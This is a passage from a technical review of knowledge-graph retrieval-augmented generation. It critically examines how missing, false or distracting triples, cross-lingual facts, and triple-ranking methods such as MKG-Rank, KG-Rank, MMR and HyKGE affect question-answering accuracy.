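On WebQSP, removing one well-chosen triple per question lowered RoG's performance more than twice as much as removing a fifth of the graph at random. On CWQ the two deletions lowered it by about the same amount, probably because CWQ's paths are longer and random deletion breaks more of them. A one-hop path has an 80% chance of staying intact after the random deletion, but a four-hop path has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

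Every damaged graph still gave better results than no graph. This is consistent with Canedo's near-zero scores because the damage here was much milder. A question often has several paths to its answer, and many questions have several answers, so breaking one path usually leaves another path or answer available.

However, the systems made poor use of the facts that remained. Zhou and colleagues asked which country Justin Bieber was born in, after removing the triple that gives his nationality as Canada. The graph still showed that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". Both had retrieved only part of the path that leads to Canada.

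Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of these failures don't reflect poor reasoning. Sometimes the deleted triple can't be inferred from the others, so no system could recover the answer from the graph. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, points out that existing benchmarks often contain questions that a triple in the graph answers directly. Such questions don't test inference from an incomplete graph.

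In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) tested a method that recovers missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph. The method kept its advantage over comparable methods across several language models, which they take as a sign that stronger models alone don't make up for missing graph evidence.

### Which missing facts matter most

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, tested whether it matters where in the graph facts are missing. They took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting triples, and removed up to 30% of the triples. They removed them either at random, from those that touch the question's entities but not the answer, or from those at or next to the answer. The table shows the resulting change in F1 points for some of the 13 systems.

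| System | F1 with all triples | Random removal | Removal near the question | Removal near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | −6.1 | +0.5 | −15.8 |
| NuTrea | 77.2 | −1.9 | +9.9 | −12.2 |
| NSM | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | −12.1 |

Removing triples near the answer did the most damage in all 13 systems, lowering scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Some of this loss is expected because the removal can delete every triple that names the answer. The four language models that read the triples directly lost an average of 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest, where other triples could replace the missing ones.

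Removing triples near the question lowered the language models' scores by at most three points. These triples may not all have been distractors, because on a two-hop question the first link of the answer path also touches the question's entity and not the answer. In the warfarin example, (metronidazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) could be removed if the graph treated another drug or enzyme as the answer. The budget is also only an upper limit, so if a graph has few triples near the question, fewer than 30% disappear, which makes the loss look smaller.

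NuTrea and NSM are neural networks that choose an answer from the nodes of the graph. Both improved when triples near the question were removed, with NSM's score rising from 46.7 to 70.8. Surplus facts can therefore do a lot of harm to systems that work this way.

### False facts

A false triple can displace a true fact, which leaves a gap, and it can also supply a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) took subgraphs that contained the answer path and some neighbouring facts. They then either deleted 10% to 90% of the nodes or replaced them with random, unrelated nodes from the same graph. Replacement turns true triples into false ones, so the experiment allows a rough comparison of the two effects. The table gives exact-match accuracy on 2,000 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0.

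| Model | Intact | 90% of nodes deleted | 90% of nodes replaced | Relative loss from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.60 | 19.16 | 17.64 | 65% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.84 | 13.21 | 11.98 | 64% |
| Vicuna 13B | 42.98 | 18.48 | 17.51 | 59% |

Replacing a true fact with a false one seems to do nearly all its damage through the loss of the true fact. Dai and colleagues conclude that incorrect facts do more harm than missing ones, but the difference is only 1.0 to 1.5 points in this table. On their KQAPro question set, Vicuna 13B did slightly better with replaced nodes than with deleted ones. ChatGPT showed a bigger gap on a third set, QALD-7, but it amounts to about five of the 64 questions.

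Random replacement creates crude falsehoods, though. It might produce the triple (metronidazole, inhibits, Lake Geneva), which few models would use. The false triple about cefalexin in the warfarin example is much more dangerous, because it has the right form and names a drug in the question.

Experiments with text passages suggest that plausible falsehoods do more damage. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) started from retrieved documents that contained the answer and altered one of them. On MedQA, accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% when the altered document conflicted with the answer. These percentages would fit a test of only 57 questions, in which case the drop is seven questions. A document that negated the fact often left accuracy higher, which *Sieve and Sage* attributes to models matching words and relying on parametric knowledge instead of reading carefully.

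Anyone who can write to a graph could also plant false triples, and Canedo warns that models give no signal when the supplied evidence is wrong.

### Are larger models more fragile?

Dai and colleagues also concluded from the same experiment that larger models are less robust to a damaged graph. They based this on how many points each model's score dropped. On LC-QuAD 2.0, replacing 90% of the nodes lowered ChatGPT's score by 32.96 points, Vicuna 13B's by 25.47 and Vicuna 7B's by 20.86, so the drop appears to increase steadily with model size.

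Comparing drops in points penalises models that started higher. ChatGPT started at 50.60 and Vicuna 7B at 32.84, so ChatGPT had more points to lose. As a share of the starting score, the losses are about 65% for ChatGPT, 64% for Vicuna 7B and 59% for Vicuna 13B, so Vicuna 13B held up best and the other two are nearly equal. With half the nodes replaced, the relative losses are 20%, 21% and 18%, in the same order. On KQAPro, the smallest model lost the largest share.

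ChatGPT also comes from a different family, and OpenAI has not published its size. Only the two Vicuna models allow a comparison of size with most other things equal, and the larger one was more robust in relative terms. The two Qwen models in *MissDiag* show the same pattern even in absolute terms, with the 14B model losing fewer points than the 7B model from every kind of removal, despite starting from a higher score.

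Newer models also seem to cope better with noisy text documents. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that with ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o mini lost no accuracy as the share of noisy documents grew, while GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply and was lowest at a share of 80%. This compares two model generations and doesn't isolate the effect of size. But none of these results supports advising teams with larger models to worry more about noise.

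### One question, five graphs

Most of these experiments test one or two faults each, with different questions and models, so their numbers are hard to compare. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that asks a system each question five times, each time with a different version of the same graph. It has 4,028 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, all multiple choice. Each question's four options include the true answer, a false substitute and "Insufficient information to answer", and they stay the same across the five versions.

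The example question asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. For each version, the table shows the change to the graph, the answer counted as correct, and the accuracy of two retrieval systems. RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries and retrieves from it, while the other system, modelled on FAICO, looks for connected subgraphs. Both pass what they select to the same language model, Qwen3.5-35B.

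| Version | Graph | Correct answer | RAPTOR | FAICO-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Paris leads to France, and France to the euro | Euro | 62.16% | 31.33% |
| Broken | One link on that path is missing | Insufficient information | 52.58% | 69.86% |
| Type matching | Plausible rivals join the graph, such as the French franc as a former currency | Euro | 56.28% | 31.63% |
| Topological | Highly connected entities join the graph, such as Europe | Euro | 55.88% | 31.26% |
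| Swapping | The French franc takes the euro's place | French franc | 40.47% | 19.71% |

Pham and colleagues also tested LightRAG and a framework itself called GraphRAG, but too many runs of both systems failed or were missing for a fair comparison.

Accuracy on the broken graphs isn't enough to judge a system. The FAICO-style system scores best on them but does very badly when the evidence is complete, so it appears to choose "Insufficient information" too readily. Its score may also be inflated because about 99% of the broken graphs contain the words "Unknown entity", which could signal to a model that something is missing. Real graphs with gaps have no such label.

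A model that answers "euro" from memory when the path is broken gets no credit, although the answer is true. This is deliberate, because GRACE measures whether a system follows its evidence. The same rule applies in the swapping version, where the benchmark counts the false answer as correct. For someone worried about errors in a graph, RAPTOR's 40.47% is therefore the rate at which the system adopted a false fact, and a lower figure would be better. (The FAICO-style system's 19.71% is lower mainly because it rarely commits to an answer.)

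### Does noise harm selection more than reading?

GRACE also includes a control in which the same Qwen model reads the whole graph, with no step that selects facts. On the clean graph, the control scored 62.76%, almost the same as RAPTOR. Adding plausible distractors to the graph lowered the control's score by only 0.62 points, to 62.14%, while RAPTOR's fell by 5.88 points.

The questions, distractors and answering model were the same in both cases, so most of RAPTOR's loss must have arisen before the model read anything. The summaries may have mixed the right fact with wrong ones, or the search may have picked the wrong part of the tree. The multiple-choice format may also have helped the model that read the whole graph, since it could only answer with a distractor that was among the four options, but the same limit applied to RAPTOR.

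*PAGE-RAG* (2026) supplies similar evidence from text retrieval. Its test added 5, 10 or 20 distracting documents to the pool of candidates, but the model always read five items. F1 fell by 2.68, 4.07 and 5.26 points on HotpotQA and by 5.65, 6.97 and 7.86 points on 2Wiki, both of which are sets of multi-hop questions. The added documents could lower F1 only by taking the place of other items among those five.

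The position of a bad triple matters for the same reason. In *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), false triples and gaps within two hops of the question's entities made existing graph retrievers drift away from the right evidence. Faults spread across the whole graph did less harm because fewer of them lay on a path the retriever followed. Similarly, when KAPING searched two hops out, many more Mintaka questions became answerable, but the ten triples it selected contained the answer hardly more often than before.

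There is good evidence that noise can also harm reading. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) put text passages directly into the prompts of small Llama models and varied the share of hard (more misleading) distractors. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 1B answered 68.5% of one set of questions correctly when all the distractors were easy and 58.5% when 1% were hard. At 128,000 tokens, making 1% of them hard lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 35.0%.

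Length may explain much of the difference from the results with triples. At 4,000 tokens, the shortest context in the test, 1% hard distractors lowered accuracy only from 76.0% to 75.0%, even for this very small model. Canedo's prompts were shorter still. Fifty triples written as plain sentences average 644 tokens, so 200 would come to roughly 2,600. The finding that extra triples do no measurable harm comes from these short prompts, and extending it to a system that gives a model thousands of triples would be risky. At 4,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy also fell to 60.0% when 80% of the distractors were hard, so accuracy can drop even with a short prompt if most of it is misleading.

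When a capable model is given a prompt of up to a few hundred triples, distractors seem to do harm mainly by pushing the answer path out of the prompt. A system with room for more triples can reduce this risk by keeping more of them. A strict filter may increase the risk, because it also has to choose which triples to keep, and mistakenly removing one can break the path.

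## Facts in a different language from the question

Knowledge graphs such as Wikidata and UMLS represent each node by an identifier, with names in various languages attached as labels. *MST5* (2024), a system for answering questions in many languages, builds on the idea that such a graph is language-neutral. The graph stays neutral as long as a program works with the identifiers, as in *Text-to-SPARQL Goes Beyond English* (2025), where models turn a non-English question into a formal database query. But GraphRAG gives the model triples as text, so the labels have to be in some language.

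Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) note in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* that almost all curated medical databases are in English. A medical question in Korean or Swahili will therefore mostly retrieve English facts, perhaps with some UMLS labels in other languages.

The mismatch can do harm in three ways. First, the model may have the right triple but use it poorly, because it processes that language less well or has to connect labels in two languages. In the warfarin example, the string "CYP2C9" appears in both triples and links them into an answer path. If one triple used a Japanese name for the enzyme, the model would have to infer that both names refer to the same enzyme, since linearised triples leave out the identifier.

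Retrieval may also return the same fact in five languages, and a program that removes duplicates by matching identical strings will keep all five.

The third problem arises when a system mistranslates a medical term before searching. In Spain, "constipado" describes someone with a cold, but in parts of Latin America it means constipated. A program that translates the word without its sentence can retrieve true, relevant-looking English facts about the wrong complaint. This is the Poseidon error again, and translating the retrieved triples would not fix it.

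### How MKG-Rank works

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MKG-Rank*, extended KG-Rank, the system from Yang and colleagues, to multiple-choice medical questions in Japanese, Chinese, Swahili and Korean. It works like this:

1. Extract the medical terms. A language model picks up to three from the question and at most one from each option, so a four-option question yields no more than seven.
2. Translate only those terms into English. Li and colleagues argue that translating everything costs more and distorts medical meaning.
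3. Look up each English term in UMLS and collect its triples. The system keeps a local copy of every result.
4. Rank the triples. An embedding model called UMLS-BERT scores their similarity to the question, and then the MedCPT cross-encoder, which reads the question, options and triples together, filters them further.
5. Convert the remaining triples into statements in the answering model's "preferred language". In the same step, the model reasons over the triples and compresses material that might get in the way. Li and colleagues call this declarative conversion.
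6. Answer. The model gets the statements along with the original question and options, and returns the letter of an option. The prompt allows it to use its own knowledge and suggests that it try answering in English.

When UMLS returns nothing useful, the system prompts the model to write background information from its own knowledge, and BM25, a word-matching search method, picks out the most relevant fragments. Li and colleagues give the example of a question for which the retrieved term was "cylindrical power". No graph fact reaches the model in such cases, so correct answers can't be used to judge the graph's value. The paper doesn't report how many questions were handled this way.

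The local copies cut lookup time from 14 seconds to 0.0009 seconds. The abstract gives the second figure as the average retrieval time, but it can only apply to terms the system has already looked up.

In the ranking step, Li and colleagues measure similarity to the question but mention translating only the extracted terms. Both ranking models were trained on English medical text, so their scores may be unreliable if they receive the question in Korean. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) also use MedCPT in *MATRI*, a maternal-health chatbot for India, but give it an English version of each query.

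### Results by language and model

The table shows accuracy without the graph and with MKG-Rank.

| Model | Japanese (450 questions) | Chinese (886) | Swahili (725) | Korean (725) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 74.00 → 80.22 | 84.54 → 81.60 | 44.28 → 50.90 | 67.72 → 71.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.33 → 70.00 | 50.00 → 72.69 | 36.55 → 62.34 | 32.97 → 68.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.11 → 76.44 | 50.90 → 63.21 | 40.28 → 51.03 | 56.55 → 68.55 |
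| GPT-4o mini | 77.33 → 80.88 | 62.08 → 70.32 | 66.90 → 72.14 | 71.59 → 76.69 |
| GPT-4o | 83.78 → 84.44 | 66.59 → 81.83 | 75.86 → 83.31 | 78.21 → 86.34 |

Accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 cases. The largest gain was 35.03 points, for Llama on Korean, and the smallest was 0.66 points, or three questions, for GPT-4o on Japanese.

The exception is Qwen on Chinese, which lost 2.94 points, or about 26 questions. Li and colleagues say that English medical knowledge interferes with Qwen's reasoning because it trained on a large amount of Chinese text. They could be right, but Qwen gained 6.22 points on Japanese with English facts. Qwen's unaided score on Chinese was also the highest in the table, so it had the least to gain there. The suggestion to answer in English might also have hurt, whatever language the facts were in. Giving Qwen the same facts in Chinese would have tested the explanation. It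 is also odd that the facts were in English, since the conversion step is supposed to use the model's preferred language.

If MKG-Rank works mainly by closing a language gap, it should help most where the gap is widest. The Korean and Swahili questions both come from Global MMLU, a translated collection, and cover the same three medical subjects. Excluding Llama, the models started about 12 points lower in Swahili than in Korean, but the average gains were almost the same, at 7.5 and 7.3 points.

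### Why the gains don't isolate language

When Li and colleagues removed declarative conversion, accuracy fell for both Qwen and GPT-4o mini, especially for GPT-4o mini on Swahili. They blame the mixture of languages in the raw triples. But removing the step also means that the model gets more facts, as triples instead of sentences, and without the extra reasoning. Any of these changes could account for the fall, and the change from sentences to triples might matter even if everything were in English.

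In the same test on Llama 3.1 70B, however, conversion lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that the converted text was too long for the model. (The figure's caption describes a test of the ranking step, but the heading and the discussion are both about conversion.) Llama 3.1 70B had by far the largest gains, yet it did better with raw, multilingual triples than with converted text, so its 35-point gain on Korean can't have come from putting the facts into a language it handles better.

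Much of Llama's gain more likely came from answer format. Li and colleagues marked any response as wrong if it expressed uncertainty or listed several candidates. Without the graph, Llama 3.1 70B scored 43.33% on Japanese, while the 8B model from the same family scored 48.22%. The larger model is unlikely to know less medicine. In tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues, a 70B Llama model answered 72.8% of medical questions correctly in Kazakh without retrieval. Those questions were different, but a score of 33% in Korean still seems more likely to reflect a failure to give one clear letter than a lack of knowledge.

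MKG-Rank's final prompt includes a statement that one of the four options is correct and an instruction to answer with only the letter. That wording could fix the failure by itself. The paper includes the prompts for MKG-Rank's stages but none for the baseline. If the baseline prompt was less strict, the comparison has the same prompt mismatch that led Canedo to retract a finding.

A simpler baseline, translating the whole question into English and using no graph, is also missing. Without retrieval, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 84.0% in English and 53.6% in Basque on the 125 questions that Yeginbergen and colleagues used. The language of the question alone makes a difference of 30 points, so translation might improve accuracy more than the graph does.

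The other models still improved, some by a large margin. GPT-4o, for example, gained 15.24 points on Chinese. These gains are decent evidence that the whole system helps, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from fixing the language of the facts.

### The control that would settle it

A simple experiment is needed that gives the model the same triples for each question in English, in the question's language and in a mixture of languages. The order of the triples, the prompt and the question should stay the same. UMLS could supply many of the names, but the relations would still need translating. The model should answer with a letter, and the scorer should count unusable replies separately from wrong ones. A run with the same prompt and no facts would show what the facts add.

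A variation could measure how much repetition lowers answer accuracy. In a prompt with room for ten facts, the spare slots could hold copies of one fact in other languages, copies in the same language, or nothing.

Li and colleagues didn't run a test like this. The closest graph result is in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026), where Portuguese triples raised accuracy on Portuguese questions from 53.40% to 75.06%. Triples can therefore be useful in languages other than English, but the triples and questions were in the same language, so the result doesn't show how a mismatch affects accuracy.

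The rest of the evidence comes from text passages, and applying it to graphs is a guess. A triple is mostly names, which may be harder to recognise across languages than ordinary sentences because they have less context. But a triple is also short and has a predictable form, which may make it easier to understand.

### Can models use passages in another language?

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, came closest to running the control. One of their tests used multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, the source of MKG-Rank's Korean and Swahili questions. Each model got one passage containing the answer, either in the question's language or in another. The table gives average accuracy across 42 languages.

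| Model | No passage | Passage in the question's language | Passage in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 46.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.8 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 58.4 | 57.0 |

The language of the passage made almost no difference, even for these small models. The passages weren't translations of each other, though, so their content varied along with their language.

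Qi and colleagues also used XQuAD, a reading-comprehension set with the same passages in 12 languages. Models answered considerably better when the passage was in the question's language. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the same in *MLAIRE* when they gave Qwen2.5 7B either an English passage or its equivalent in the question's language. But both tests compared the wording of each answer with a reference in the question's language, so a correct answer could be marked wrong if the model replied in the passage's language, as often happened. Qi and colleagues still found a gap after accepting those replies, and traced many of the remaining misses to synonyms, paraphrases and different spellings of foreign names. Much of the loss seems to arise when the model writes its answer. Asking for a multiple-choice letter avoids most of this loss, but a system that writes advice for patients still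 faces it.

Combining facts across languages may be harder than reading one passage. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) used questions that need two news articles to answer, one in English and one in German, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, and added six distracting articles. The material was switched to English one part at a time. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 57.58% at the start, 58.25% with the question in English, 61.16% with the supporting articles in English too, and 61.58% with everything in English. Switching the supporting articles accounted for 2.9 of the 4 points gained.

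This more closely resembles a multi-hop graph question, because an answer path can also have one triple in each language. A loss of about three points is plausible for such paths, but GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody seems to have measured the loss with triples.

### When language affects which fact the model trusts

The mismatch may matter more when the model has to choose between facts. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave models an English question, a set of documents and a statement, and checked whether they cited the document that supports the statement. They varied that document's language and kept the others in English. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. For Aya 23 8B, the figures were 60.0% and 22.4%.

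In another test with one relevant and one irrelevant document, accuracy fell when only the relevant one was in another language, and rose when only the irrelevant one was. But the models don't always favour English. When the question was in another language, they usually cited most accurately if the supporting document was in that language too.

If the same holds for triples, a model answering an English question might be more likely to pick the wrong drug when the only evidence against metronidazole is in Japanese and the false triple about cefalexin is in English. Ki and colleagues measured citations, not answers, so the effect on accuracy could be much smaller. Qi and colleagues measured answers and found that distractors in the question's language were, in most cases, only slightly more harmful than those in other languages.

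A passage's language can also affect whether it gets into the prompt. Jang and colleagues tested 33 retrievers on collections that contain every passage in several languages. On XQuAD, multilingual-e5-large ranked the version in the question's language above its translations for 99.92% of questions. pplx-embed-v1-4b did so for 51.51%, but it was the best of the 33 at ranking relevant passages of any language near the top.

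A ranker that treats translations as equally relevant could fill all ten places with one fact in ten languages. This is easy to avoid with a graph like UMLS, which gives all the names of a concept the same identifier. A program can merge the copies before ranking and print one, ideally in the language the model handles best. Text passages have no such identifiers, and *CroSearch-R1* (2026) reports that the accuracy of other retrieval methods fell significantly as the number of languages in the collection grew. It attributes the fall to interference between languages, though duplicates taking up places could also contribute.

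### Whether to translate before the search

MKG-Rank translates terms first because UMLS is mostly English. Work on text retrieval gives this some support. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025), a study of Arabic and English collections, identifies the mismatch between the user's language and the document's as the root cause of its retrieval failures. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, found that translating Korean questions into English raised the share of questions for which the search found a correct passage from 15.62% to 24.81%. They attribute this to English Wikipedia holding the great majority of the correct passages. After adjusting for that, they found that retrievers work best when the question and the document share a language, which is another reason to search an English graph in English.

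MATRI, a system by Jha and colleagues, answers questions in English, Hindi and Assamese from written guidelines, not a graph. It searches with the query in its original language instead of translating it first, because they argue that translation can distort how people describe symptoms and how severe they are. They compared the two approaches on 781 real queries, with a language model as judge and scores from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

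| Measure | Translate first | Search in the original language |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| Completeness | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| Flagging emergencies | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Answering in the user's language | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Grounding | 2.05 | 2.34 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that translating first makes answers worse despite "slightly" better grounding. But the difference in grounding is the largest in the table, and grounding is the only score that directly measures whether the retrieved documents contained the information needed to answer. The answers without translation may still have been a little better because the model could draw on its own knowledge. The averages also include English queries, which translation wouldn't change, so the effects on Hindi and Assamese could be larger in either direction.

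The results of searching in the original language also depend on the embedding model. MATRI uses a multilingual E5 model. *STELLA* (2026) matched questions in six languages to English aerospace passages, and what appears to be the same E5 model averaged 0.199, compared with 0.603 for Qwen3-Embedding.

MATRI's result doesn't transfer easily to a graph. A patient's description of symptoms can lose a lot of meaning in translation, but MKG-Rank translates single terms, which then have to match the names of nodes. An ambiguous word like "constipado" could be mistranslated, and Li and colleagues don't report how often their translations were wrong.

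A system could also search with both versions. For Basque and Kazakh, Yeginbergen and colleagues got their best results by retrieving half the evidence in English and the rest in the question's language. A graph system could look up both the original term and its translation, and treat a disagreement between the two identifiers as a warning that the translation may be wrong. This works only if the graph has a label in the question's language, and such labels are least likely to exist in the languages where the check would be most useful.

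## Ranking and filtering triples by relevance

A single UMLS node can have thousands of triples, far more than fit in most prompts, so a GraphRAG system has to choose among them, usually by relevance. A good choice can raise accuracy both by getting the answer path into the prompt and by keeping distractors out. Published results rarely separate these two effects, so it is hard to predict how much a filter will help a strong model that already handles distractors well.

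### Similarity and a top-k cut

The simplest method is KAPING's, which keeps the k triples whose vectors lie closest to the question's. For a question vector q and a triple vector t, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The method is fast because a program can compute the triples' vectors before anyone asks a question.

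The main weakness of relevance ranking is that it scores each triple separately, while an answer path consists of several triples. The question about warfarin and the two antibiotics does not mention CYP2C9, so the triple (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP2C9) shares only the drug's name with the question, as does the useless triple about warfarin's approval date. The cutoff is also the same for every question, regardless of the length of its answer path.

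### How KG-Rank orders triples

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to order the one-hop triples from UMLS. All three use UmlsBERT embeddings.

- Similarity ranking works as above.
- Answer expansion has a language model write a draft answer with no facts supplied, then ranks the triples by their similarity to the question and draft together. The draft can supply terms that the question lacks, such as CYP2C9.
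- Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) lowers a triple's score if it resembles triples already chosen.

A reranker can then reorder the results. KG-Rank uses the MedCPT cross-encoder, which processes the question and a triple together, so it can capture interactions between them that a comparison of separately computed vectors can't. The cross-encoder must run once for every question-triple pair, so KG-Rank applies it only after a less compute-intensive ranking. MKG-Rank, the multilingual extension, keeps both steps.

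### MMR and the duplicate triple

MMR comes from a 1998 method for ordering documents. In its common form, it repeatedly picks the triple with the highest value of

score(t) = λ · sim(q, t) − (1 − λ) · overlap(t)

Here overlap(t) is the similarity between t and the closest triple already chosen, and λ is the weight on relevance. Suppose λ is 0.7 and MMR has already picked (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP2C9). The similarities below are invented for the example.

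| Candidate | Relevance | Overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Coumadin, metabolised by, CYP2C9) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.325 |
| (metronidazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.370 |

If the prompt has room for two triples, ranking by similarity alone would keep the warfarin triple and its Coumadin duplicate, leaving the model with no fact about either antibiotic. MMR replaces the duplicate with the metronidazole triple, which completes the answer path, but only if the weight λ is not above 0.76. Above that, MMR selects the duplicate too.

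MMR can also exclude an important fact. The false triple (cefalexin, inhibits, CYP2C9) is worded almost exactly like the metronidazole triple, so it might have the same relevance and the same overlap with the warfarin triple. If MMR picks the false triple first, and its overlap with the metronidazole triple is 0.90, the metronidazole triple's score falls to 0.22, below that of the Coumadin duplicate. Questions that compare two drugs often need two similarly worded triples, and MMR penalizes the second as a near-repeat.

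KG-Rank's version differs from the common form in two respects. It subtracts the average similarity to all the chosen triples, not the highest, and the weight on that penalty grows with each pick:

score(t) = sim(q, t) − (w_base + δn) · mean similarity to the n chosen triples

Averaging similarity over the selected triples lets duplicates through more easily late in the process. If ten triples have already been selected and a candidate repeats one of them, with a similarity of 0.97 to that one and 0.40 to each of the other nine, its average is only 0.46. The growing weight doesn't fix this, because it also raises the penalty on new facts.

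### KG-Rank's results

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on four sets of questions that call for long answers: LiveQA (104 consumer health questions), the biology and medical parts of ExpertQA (96 and 504 questions, with expert-verified answers) and MedicationQA (690 questions). They scored the responses against reference answers using ROUGE-L and three other automatic measures: BERTScore and MoverScore, which compare word embeddings, and BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how a person would rate the match. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores for GPT-4.

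| Question set | No graph | Similarity | Answer expansion | MMR | Similarity + MedCPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveQA | 18.89 | 19.35 | 19.24 | 19.32 | 19.44 |
| ExpertQA biology | 23.00 | 25.90 | 26.78 | 26.54 | 27.20 |
| ExpertQA medical | 25.45 | 27.61 | 27.98 | 27.78 | 28.08 |
| MedicationQA | 14.41 | 16.05 | 16.13 | 15.89 | 16.19 |

Most of the gain comes with plain similarity ranking. MedCPT adds another 0.09 to 1.30 points, and MMR does better than similarity on two sets and worse on the other two. The main results include no run with unranked or randomly chosen triples, so they can't show how much of the gain with similarity ranking is due to the ranking and how much to having any UMLS facts at all.

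When Yang and colleagues replaced MedCPT with a general-purpose reranker from Cohere, GPT-4's ROUGE-L score on LiveQA fell to 18.72, below its scores with similarity ranking alone and with no graph.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge factual accuracy, using criteria from two resident physicians. Across the four sets, GPT-4 preferred the KG-Rank answer 847 times and the unaided answer 11 times, and called 532 ties. This result is more encouraging, but GPT-4 was judging its own answers, and no physician rated them. On Mintaka, where answers are either right or wrong, a version of KG-Rank for general knowledge raised accuracy from 60.40% to 61.90%, or 15 more correct answers per 1,000 questions.

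### Searching with a draft answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HyKGE*, rely on a draft answer much more heavily than KG-Rank does. They use it to search the graph as well as to rank what the search returns:

1. A language model writes an exploratory answer to the question.
2. A second model extracts the medical entities from the question and the draft. It ignores whatever relations the draft asserts between them.
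3. An embedding model links the entities to nodes in the graph.
4. The system collects chains of up to three hops that connect any two of those nodes.
5. It cuts the question and the draft into short overlapping fragments, and a reranker compares every chain with every fragment. The ten best chains survive.
6. The answering model gets the question and the ten chains, but not the draft.

The fragments are included because patients' questions are often vague and wordy, while the chains are full of medical terms. In one example, a person with stomach reflux after meals asked which medicine to take. The question yielded one entity and the draft yielded 23. The search returned 125 chains, many of them irrelevant or repeated.

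Jiang and colleagues tested the system on Chinese medical exam questions, 2,819 from MMCU-Medical and a sample of 4,000 from CMB-Exam. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from GPT-3.5.

| System | MMCU-Medical | CMB-Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 43.52 | 38.40 |
| Plain graph retrieval, no filter | 38.74 | 38.00 |
| HyKGE | 49.65 | 45.94 |
| HyKGE without the draft | 41.08 | 34.40 |
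| HyKGE without fragments | 47.87 | 42.33 |
| HyKGE without the reranker | 46.38 | 41.44 |

Plain retrieval lowered GPT-3.5's score on MMCU-Medical by almost five points, so in this case an unfiltered graph was worse than none. The reranker added 3.3 and 4.5 points. The draft had a much larger effect, and without it the system did worse than GPT-3.5 alone.

But the ablation probably exaggerates the draft's value. HyKGE looks only for chains between two nodes, so without a draft it has nothing to connect when a question contains one entity, like the one about reflux. A system designed to work without a draft would at least fetch the triples around that node. Jiang and colleagues write that HyKGE without the draft still beats plain graph retrieval, but it scored 3.6 points lower on CMB-Exam.

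Doctors also rated the retrieved material for relevance, on what appears to be a scale from −100 to 100. For MMCU-Medical, removing the fragments lowered the rating from 59.57 to 38.30 but reduced accuracy by only 1.8 points.

### When the draft is wrong

A draft can contain mistakes that do little damage. In the reflux example, the draft advised against calcium carbonate. But because it named the drug, the search found a chain that lists excess stomach acid as an indication for it, and the final answer included calcium carbonate. Dropping the draft's relations at step 2 is a sensible precaution against such mistakes.

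A draft that never mentions the right entity is more dangerous, because the search may never reach the facts that would correct it. The precaution at step 2 also doesn't cover step 5, where the fragments still contain the draft's claims. If the draft for the warfarin question asserted that cefalexin inhibits CYP2C9, the false triple would match that fragment almost word for word and rank first, and the model would get its own mistake back as evidence. KG-Rank's answer expansion carries the same risk because it encodes the whole draft.

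Jiang and colleagues report one corrected error but no test with deliberately wrong drafts, which would show how often such errors are corrected. The method should also help least with topics missing from the model's training data, such as a company's private data or an unfamiliar drug, because the model can't write a useful draft about them. A graph is most valuable for these topics.

### Asking the model to rank the triples

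The answering model can also do the ranking. In *DALK*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a graph about Alzheimer's disease from 9,764 scientific papers. For each question, DALK collects paths between the question's entities, along with the triples around them. It then prompts GPT-3.5 to pick the five most useful triples, which GPT-3.5 uses to answer the question.

The test questions came from four medical sets, filtered for relevance to Alzheimer's. The table gives accuracy.

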